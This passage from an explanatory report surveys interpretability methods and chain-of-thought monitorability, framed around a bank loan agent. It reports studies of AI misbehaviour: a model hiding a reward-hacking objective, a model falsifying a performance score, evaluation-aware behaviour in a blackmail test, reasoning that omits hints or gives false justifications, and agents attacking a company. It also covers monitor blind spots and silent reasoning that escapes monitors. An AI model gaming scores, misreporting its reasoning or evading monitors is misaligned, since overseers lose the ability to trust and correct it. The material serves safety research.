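The method needed less than 1 per cent of the data that competing methods used to reach the same accuracy, and its circuits usually had fewer connections. The team applied it to models of up to 27 billion weights, far larger than OpenAI's sparse models, but in the larger models they replaced just one matrix and left the rest dense. They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices only in GPT-2 Small, where small errors added up and the remaining values needed more training. The product is an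 approximation, so a circuit found in it may differ from what the original matrix does.

Sparser weights don't guarantee a simpler computation. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), removing weights from an image model after training made its weights more modular but did not make its computation more modular. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) takes the second route and tries to narrow the efficiency gap by making the internal codes sparse and arranging them in a hierarchy.

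### Why the route through a model is not an explanation

Many large language models leave most of their weights unused for any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Nearly all the weights inside an expert are still nonzero, so these models are not sparse in OpenAI's sense.

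The router gives every expert a score and converts the scores into shares with softmax. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their shares are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. A model that uses the top two would then compute

output = 0.64 × output of expert 1 + 0.24 × output of expert 2

and skip the others. The bank could easily log these choices. If expert 1 handled debt and expert 2 handled grammar, the log would show roughly how the model dealt with the application.

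Experts rarely divide the work so neatly. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and sorted features into about 50 groups by meaning. In one layer of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, an average expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups. A fully specialized expert's features would all fall into one group, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 16.6. The experts therefore have some focus, but each covers many unrelated subjects.

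Training may encourage each expert to handle a mix of unrelated subjects. Developers usually penalise a router that overuses some experts, so that all of them get enough training. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to avoid the penalty. Unrelated subjects can also share an expert with little interference because they seldom appear together.

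Lasy and colleagues wrote descriptions that combine several features for each expert. A language model using them to predict the router's choices scored 0.49, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on which tokens each expert usually receives. The combined descriptions explain why the router chose an expert, but not what the expert then did.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that an expert's output may be close to zero even when the router sends it a token. They looked at what each expert adds to the running state instead of which tokens it receives, and reached a more favourable conclusion. In their account, experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in broad fields such as biology.

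They also found that single neurons inside experts often track a concept better than single neurons in dense models, especially when the router uses a small share of the experts. The comparison covered 12 models and 58 concepts, but it took the best result from any layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, from any expert, which gave those models many more chances to produce a good match. The two studies may also be compatible, since an expert could receive tokens on many subjects but change the state strongly for only a few of them.

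Designers can make experts easier to interpret by making each one extremely simple. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii, 2026) describes a design in which an expert can only add more or less of one fixed direction to the state. People can look up which words that direction makes more likely. The router chooses experts by comparing the state with a direction stored for each expert, and people can inspect these stored directions too. About 15 per cent of the experts specialised in a recognisable category such as time, geography or finance. An auditor could run a clean experiment by switching off one of these experts, but most experts had no recognisable category.

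## Tracing the computation inside an ordinary trained network

Readable models, concept layers and sparse training all require a developer to build the model in an unusual way. Nearly all AI systems in use today, including the kind a bank would rent for its loan agent, are ordinary networks that nobody designed to be readable. To find out whether such a network computed something like "unstable income" before it refused a loan, researchers have to work with the weights that training produced. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this.

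### More features than numbers

Researchers think superposition is one cause of polysemanticity, where a single unit responds to unrelated things. A network in superposition represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units.

Suppose a network's running state has only two numbers, and the network needs to store three features. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

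| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 0 |
| Tennis | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A file that mentions a missed payment produces the state (1, 0). A later layer checks for a feature by multiplying the state by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding the products. This gives 1 for the missed payment and −0.5 for each other feature. If the layer then replaces negative results with 0, a common step in neural networks, it correctly detects only the missed payment.

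Features that are present at the same time interfere with each other. A file that mentions both a missed payment and tennis produces the state (0.5, 0.87), and the same check gives 0.5 for each feature instead of 1. Sharing therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, which is common because most concepts are absent from most text.

Neither number in this example has a sensible label. The first rises for missed payments and falls for tennis and cooking, while the second rises for tennis and falls for cooking. The features are easy to name only if you know their three directions. A state with thousands of numbers has room for a vast number of directions that barely interfere with each other.

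### Probes and sparse autoencoders

If an auditor knows which feature she wants, she can look for its direction with a probe. She runs the model on files with and without a missed payment, saves the activations at one layer, and subtracts the average for files without a missed payment from the average for files with one. The dot product of any new activation vector from that layer with the resulting direction gives a score for "missed payment". This takes very little compute, but she has to choose the feature in advance and find labelled examples. The direction may also pick up something that tends to accompany missed payments, such as the wording of reminder letters.

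A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its first half, the encoder, converts the state h into a much longer list of feature activations a, most of which are zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each activation by a direction and adds up the results to rebuild the state. In simplified form:

a = ReLU(E·h + b)

rebuilt h = D·a

E, b and D are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Training minimises

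(h − rebuilt h)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

where the first term adds up the squared errors and the second is a penalty for using features. Suppose one description of a state uses 3 features whose activations add up to 2, and leaves an error of 0.10. Another uses 12 features that add up to 5, and leaves an error of 0.02. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.12 and 0.07, so training favours the longer description. With λ at 0.05, they are 0.20 and 0.27, and it favours the shorter one. The list of features therefore depends partly on a number that the researcher picks.

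The features are numbered but have no labels. To label one, researchers read the passages in which it is most active and look up the tokens it makes more likely. A language model can draft the label, but in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) generally found human labels more reliable. Some features don't fit any single label. For example, one that the team counted among its Michael Jordan features responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

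### Replacing part of the model with a readable copy

A sparse autoencoder describes what a network's state contains at one point, but not how the network computed that state. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic instead used transcoders. A transcoder receives the same input as a feed-forward part of the network and learns to produce the same output, but through sparse features that people can often label.

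Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the running state at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

predicted output of layer 5 = contributions from the active features of layers 1 to 5

Without this, the same feature might appear in layer after layer, making the diagram much longer. The transcoder's training loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, but this penalty applies tanh, a function that levels off at 1, to each activation. An input of 1 gives 0.76 and an input of 3 gives 0.995, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of the features in use.

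The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. When they replaced every feed-forward part of the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases, because it left out prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident. Even so, a copy whose predictions differ from the original's this often is a poor guide to it.

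The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record how far each of the transcoder's predictions was off, and add that difference back. They also fix the attention shares at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then produces exactly the same output as the original. As with the "rest" in Steerling-8B's sum, this match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is good. The correction is useful because the diagram now shows everything the features fail to explain as a separate error term.

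### From features to a graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. A model could instead have memorised a similar sentence and skipped the first step.

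Because the corrected copy holds attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" becomes active when its inputs total at least 1. A "Texas" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a connection weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2. A "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and an error term contributes −0.2. The total is 1.6, so the "Austin" feature is active. Without "Texas", the total would have been 0.4 and the feature would have stayed off.

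Calculating every such contribution produces an attribution graph, in which the points are input tokens, features, errors and possible outputs, and the arrows are contributions. About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Software then prunes the points and arrows that have little influence on the output. With the default settings, this removes about 90 per cent of the points and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. Researchers group the points by hand, for instance by putting every feature related to Texas in one box, because no automatic method they tried did this well enough.

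In the finished graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which together with "say a capital" features led to "Austin". Alongside this two-step route, the graph also contained a more direct path to the answer.

### Checking the graph against the model

A graph describes the copy, so the team tested its predictions by changing the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. For the most convincing test, they found the features for California using a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. They then suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento".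 They had fixed the labels and groups before seeing these results.

Ameisen and colleagues found a less familiar procedure in sums such as 36 + 59. One route through the graph works out the last digit, using the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Another estimates the total at about 92. Together they give 95. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, keeping the tens digit but ending as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two routes but did not fully capture how the model computes the last digit.

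These experiments provide somewhat weaker evidence than they appear to. The researchers often push a feature to the opposite of its normal value, which is a bigger change than removing it. They keep attention fixed, as in the graph, so they cannot detect effects that pass through a change in attention. They also apply each change over a range of layers, and within that range, the direct effects on other features automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

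### How much a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In only about half of the rhyming poems they studied, they found features for a planned rhyme word before the line began. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

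Fixed attention causes the largest known gap. In the loan case, a graph could show that an income figure from the second payslip reached the verdict, but not why the model attended to that payslip instead of the first. The same problem appears in a published example, where the 18-layer model was given the letter N and had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contributed to "DAG", while "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affected attention, where their method could not detect its effect.

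Interpreting these graphs is also slow. When Anthropic announced the method in March 2025, it said that people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. A loan file of 3,000 tokens would have about 300,000 active features before pruning, and each graph explains only one output token. A bank could not do this for every refusal, but in a disputed case it might pay for a single graph explaining why the model produced the token "decline".

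That graph would not show how the bank's model treats applicants in general. Researchers have tried to calculate connection weights that hold for all prompts, but superposition makes many of these weights meaningless. Millions of features share the same running state, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. This removed many of the meaningless connections, but it also ranked some extremely weak ones highly. They got their best results by restricting the analysis to a narrow subject, the addition of small numbers.

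Anyone with a suitable model can now try the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. A bank that rents a closed model would need its supplier to trace the model's computation.

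### Turning activations into words

A quicker way to inspect a state is to translate it directly into words. The logit lens, a method from 2020, converts the state at an earlier layer into token scores using the same multiplication that the model applies to its last state. It works fairly well near the end of the network but often produces nonsense in early layers, because they represent information differently.

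Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change to the state affects the final state at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. The averages form a table of numbers, J, and the lens is

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

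where h is the state, norm is a standard rescaling, and W is the model's own final multiplication.

Averaging separates general tendencies from effects specific to one text. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in three texts. A push in another direction raises it by 0.9 in the first text but lowers it by 0.4 and 0.5 in the others. The averages are 0.2 and 0, so the lens associates only the first direction with "spider". Once J has been computed, reading a state takes one extra multiplication, so the method takes far less compute than training a transcoder.

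The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", leaving the rest of the state unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer matching the new word 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

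A similar experiment shows that a probe can be misleading, because most of what it detected had little to do with how the model reached its answer. The team built a direction for each hidden intermediate answer by averaging activations, much as the auditor did for missed payments. They split each direction into a part that the lens can express as words, roughly 10 to 15 per cent of it, and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the team also stopped it from affecting the word directions in later layers.

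### What the lens misses

The model uses these word directions for some tasks but not others. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The lens showed "Spanish" during both tasks, although the model used that representation only to name the author.

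In another test, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version, accuracy fell to almost zero on two-step questions but barely changed on multiple-choice questions and on classifying opinions as positive or negative. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

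So a word's appearance in the lens does not prove that the model used it, and the model may have information that the lens does not show. For example, the model tracked line length when it had to break text at a regular width, but no number appeared in the lens unless a question required one. If a bank's model had learned to associate certain postcodes with default, that association might work in the same automatic way. An examiner would then see nothing suspicious in the lens and could wrongly conclude that the postcode had played no part.

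The lens is also limited to concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate words that the reader must connect. The output is an unordered list, so one containing "income", "expenses" and "higher" would not show which of the two was higher. Readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot interpret some of the later ones.

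Other methods produce whole sentences, which can express relationships that single words cannot. One inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model describe it, and another trains a separate model to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder with text in the middle. One half describes the activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. According to Gurnee and colleagues, these methods take much more computation and may produce fluent descriptions that have no basis in the activation, a familiar problem with written explanations.

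Their title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscience account of consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. The researchers take no position on whether the model experiences anything, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, agrees that the results do not settle the question.

### Searching for a planted flaw

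Using a tool to find an unknown fault is harder than showing that it can detect something its users already know about. For a blind test in 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and to conceal this from users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

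The exercise shows that access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams could use sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data and test the model's behaviour. A better comparison would give several teams the same access, except that some would lack the tools for reading activations. With only four teams, luck and skill could also explain much of the difference.

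Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of a response, even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens found neither in the version with it. But the researchers knew the objective and chose the two words to look for. Someone without that knowledge would have seen mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant", and might have missed "reward" and "bias".

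A second model had learned to cheat on programming tests. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which were almost absent in a normal version. Most of that signal was already present after the model was trained on synthetic documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The words may therefore partly reflect the content of those documents, and an auditor would need other evidence before calling them signs of an intention.

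### Whether the tools are worth their cost

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a discouraging result about sparse autoencoders. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request that were not in the training examples. Simple probes did better than detectors built on autoencoder features and needed far less compute. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later that year it announced a broader shift from complete reverse engineering to narrower problems on which it could measure progress.

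The features themselves also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features when their random starting points differ. In one large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features were the same in both runs. Two auditors could therefore give a bank different lists of what its model represents, just as two analysts can find different circuits for one task.

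Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B as an alternative, argue that such problems are inherent in explaining a model after it has been trained. A feature can help rebuild an activation without being a unit the model computes with, because nothing in the model's training connected the two. If they are right, better autoencoders will not help much.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that the comparison with probes uses a task that favours probes. A probe needs examples of what it is meant to detect, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault has none. Google DeepMind's team accepted that sparse autoencoders are still useful for exploring a model. Paulo and Belrose suggested treating the features as a practical way of dividing up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. The bank could therefore use a probe to watch for known problems, such as references to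 an applicant's religion, and keep the expensive methods for investigating behaviour that it cannot explain.

Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. They have a reasonable case by that standard. Few people would have predicted that a model adds two numbers by combining an estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit. Experiments on the original model support that account. The Sacramento result does not depend on whether another set of features would have worked equally well. But an auditor has to explain a particular decision and, unlike a scientist, cannot choose which cases to examine, and the graphs did not give a satisfying answer for most prompts.

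Tools that need less compute may close part of the gap. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler transcoders, or even the model's original neurons, can produce useful graphs, but they find that cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter and easier to read.

### What developers do with the tools

Anthropic has published the most detailed examples of these tools being used on large commercial models, and it uses the tools mainly to look for signs of deception or misbehaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from the pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. An auditor could have caught the false score without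 the lens by comparing the file before and after, but the readout adds evidence that the model was not simply confused about the task.

The lens can also show when a test result is falsely reassuring. In a well-known test, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and in 71 per cent of runs the model wrote that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the directions for such words, that share fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still declined in the other 93 per cent, often on ethical grounds. The original result therefore understated the risk, and reading the answers alone would not have shown by how much.

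Anthropic has also tried to change what the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 during thousands of tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it to answer with reflections based on the company's written principles. In later tests, they did not ask for reflections. They gave the model records of an agent that had invented a software bug and asked for a progress report. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens.

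Suppressing 176 of these words raised the score to 0.22, so the new representations caused most of the improvement. In a second set of tests, where the model had hidden instructions to mislead users, the same kind of suppression reversed only part of the improvement. A developer can train a model in a way that puts "honestly" in a readout, so an auditor who sees the word there would have to run such an experiment before treating it as reassuring.

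## Written reasoning as a record of a decision

Before the loan agent declines an application, it writes several paragraphs about the payslips, the debts and the missed payment. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. A bank with access to it can store it with every decision and read it without the special tools needed to interpret activations.

Investigators already depend on it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the outside investigations, said that a lack of chain-of-thought transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'*

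A model's written reasoning may be part of how it reached its decision, or it may justify a decision the network had already computed internally.

### When the steps have to appear in the text

The layers of a language model run in a fixed order. Layer 10 can use what layers 1 to 9 computed for the current token and earlier ones, but nothing from layer 11 onwards. If each step of a calculation takes one layer, a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps in a row before it produces a token. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer only as text, when the software appends the new token and the model processes it on the next pass.

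Suppose a task takes 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. If the model can do 60 steps per pass, it needs at least four passes, so it has to write at least three tokens before the answer. Those tokens are part of the computation, because the model could not have finished without them. They could still be hard for a person to interpret. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that GPT-6 Astra, a model it released that September, hides reasoning inside ordinary text about something else.

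Most loan decisions probably need far fewer steps. A large network might need only a few layers to compare debts with income and detect a missed payment, so it could determine the decision before it writes the first word. The text may still describe the reasons correctly, but the model's design does not guarantee this.

It is hard to work out how many steps a task needs. Adding up 200 payments one at a time takes 199 steps, but a network can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in eight rounds. Researchers therefore stop a model from writing any reasoning and measure which tasks it can still do.

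An auditor can also test a single decision by editing the model's written reasoning. For example, she can change "one missed payment" to "no missed payments" and let the model continue from there. If it now approves the loan, it was using that sentence. If it still declines, either the sentence made no difference or the model took the fact from the file again. To tell which, she would have to edit the file too.

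In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and Mikulik (2025), writing with researchers from several AI companies, called the readability of a model's written reasoning an imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity for safety. They asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect that readability.

### Influences that the text omits

In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. Where a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the hint appeared in its reasoning. It appeared in 25 per cent of these cases on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In the loan case, the hint might be a branch manager's note in the file that the application looks weak. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, the reasoning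 for three out of four refusals caused by the note would omit it.

Following a hint takes very little computation, so the models could do so without writing it down. The percentages therefore measure how often these models omitted something they didn't need to write, not how often a model omits a step from a long calculation.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints. An applicant who received such an argument would waste time disputing a reason that had not affected the decision.

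Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in a 2026 paper for ACL, a computational linguistics conference, that omitting a hint does not always make the reasoning unfaithful. A hint can affect the written steps without being mentioned in them. The manager's note might lead the agent to examine the applicant's spending more strictly, and the stricter calculation might produce the refusal. The text would describe the calculation accurately but omit why the agent made it so strict. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures, Exame reports.

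This is a good reason not to read the 25 per cent figure as the share of honest explanations. It would not help the borrower much, since she has an interest in knowing about the note however it influenced the verdict. The two metrics measure different things, so a bank would need to decide which one it cares about before testing its agent.

Misleading reasoning can also affect the systems that check it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had GPT-6.2 Astra review records from a simulated security exercise in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The reviewer missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. AISI notes that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain the result, so the finding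 may not apply elsewhere. In other tests, presented at the ICML conference, reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the actions. A bank that uses one model to check another should therefore test the checker both with and without the reasoning.

### Scoring how much a monitor can find out

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's evaluations, argues that for most practical purposes, observers don't need to establish that a model's reasoning is faithful. They only need to be able to use the text to identify particular things about the model's behaviour, such as whether an action will cause harm. The paper calls how well they can do this "monitorability". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term similarly and includes evidence from actions and outputs as well as reasoning.

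OpenAI measures monitorability with a second model, the monitor, which answers a yes-or-no question about what the first model did. The score is

true-positive rate × true-negative rate

Suppose the bank has 100 refusals in which the manager's note changed the verdict and 100 in which it made no difference. A monitor reads the reasoning and correctly identifies 90 of the first group and 80 of the second. Its score is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate, or 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that always answered yes would score 0, because its true-negative rate would be 0, and one that answered by coin toss would score about 0.25. Ordinary accuracy is less informative because, if the note mattered in only 5 per cent of cases, a monitor that always answered no would be right 95 per cent of the time.

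OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some make a controlled change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. In the third kind, the monitor must judge a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code in April 2026 (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so outsiders can repeat many of these tests.

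In almost every setting, a monitor that read the model's reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning generally produced higher scores. Stronger monitors also did better, and giving a monitor more time to think helped more when it could see the reasoning. But monitorability was very low in one test of whether a model was adapting its answer to please the user.

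METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a similar benefit for one model in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). It asked monitors to catch agents secretly doing a side task. With GPT-5 as the agent, access to its reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. Monitors also caught it very often without seeing any of its reasoning, which left little room for improvement.

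Each of OpenAI's evaluations tests a question that the researchers chose in advance. This limitation matters for the bank because a monitor may be good at detecting whether a manager's note influenced a decision but miss the influence of a postcode if nobody asked it about postcodes.

### The extra compute that buys readability

Larger models can do more computation inside the network for each token, so they may need to write less. To measure this, OpenAI trained models whose initial training compute differed by up to a factor of 100. It then trained each one with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. OpenAI tested every model with different amounts of reasoning and compared them at equal levels of ability.

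A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more compute. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it writes. For example, a large model with 100 billion weights would need about 200 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens, while a small model with 20 billion weights would need about 400 trillion to write 10,000 tokens. If both reach the right verdict, a bank using the small model pays for twice as much computation and gets ten times as much text.

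OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax. The bank could instead use the same compute to let the large model reason for longer, which would make it slightly more capable than the small one but harder to monitor. Accepting the tax is reasonable for a loan decision that only has to be good enough but that people must be able to check. The tax would be noticeable for a company that handles millions of requests. Инк, a Russian business magazine, describes the added expense and delay as an obstacle. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them did not fit the trend. The tests of ability also covered only mathematics, science and programming.

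Asking follow-up questions costs less, because a bank can limit them to disputed cases. After the model has answered, the auditor continues the conversation and asks, for instance, whether the manager's note affected the verdict. OpenAI found that this generally improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, and that repeating the question helped further. The improvement came mostly from the new reasoning the model wrote before its reply, and monitors that saw only the reply gained less. An auditor should therefore read this reasoning as well as the reply. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary and tried only a few forms of question.

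### How much a model can do without writing

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without a chain of thought. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of tasks that included mathematics, coding and tool use. They estimated how long a person would typically need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

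According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, the same study estimated that GPT-5.5 could solve half of the tasks for which o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, needed at least 1,500 tokens of reasoning, and do so without writing any reasoning out. That is two or three pages of text that a monitor would never see. The study's median projections put the leading models above 7 minutes by 2028 and above 25 minutes by 2030, though with considerable uncertainty.

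AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra gave a much higher figure. Using mathematics competition problems, AISI measured 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AISI had little time for the tests, and it warned that the estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

In December 2026 AISI published a wider set of measurements. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. These are estimates of how long a strong competition student would need. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind these results, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had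 expected.

Astra's September figure is more than eight times its predecessor's on the same kind of problem, and only a large amount of contamination would explain away a gap that large. The result does not mean that Redwood's projection for 2030 has come true four years early, because AISI tested only competition mathematics and Redwood used a much broader set of tasks. Models may also be unusually good at silent mathematics.

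The comparison with a person's working time is worrying for the bank, because a clerk might need ten minutes to decide a simple application. If a model can do that much credit work without writing out its reasoning, then the reasoning text is optional for most of the applications it handles. The bank could check this by rerunning old cases with the reasoning switched off. If the decisions hardly change, the model does not need the text to reach them.

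### Running the same layers several times

Some designs let a model compute for longer without writing anything. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes its running state through the same block of layers several times before writing the next token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, explains that the block's output goes straight back into it, so the intermediate results never become text. Researchers sometimes call these results "neuralese".

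An ordinary model with 60 layers has 60 sequential steps per token. If the software runs 40 of those layers five times and the other 20 once, the number is

20 + 5 × 40 = 220

The looped model can complete the 200-step task in a single pass, while the ordinary model had to write at least three tokens before its answer. Both models have the same number of weights.

Looping reduces the need for text but does not remove it. A task of 10,000 steps takes at least 167 passes in the ordinary model and 46 in the looped model with five loops, so both have to write something along the way. With 50 loops, the looped model would have 2,020 steps per token and would need only five passes. It can still write a full chain of thought if it has been trained to.

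Each token in this example takes more than three times as much computation as it did without the loops. Developers save money if a looped model can replace a larger one or generate fewer tokens. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. He also mentions Prefix Sliding, which saves compute in a different way, by keeping the original prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens but discarding many of those in between.

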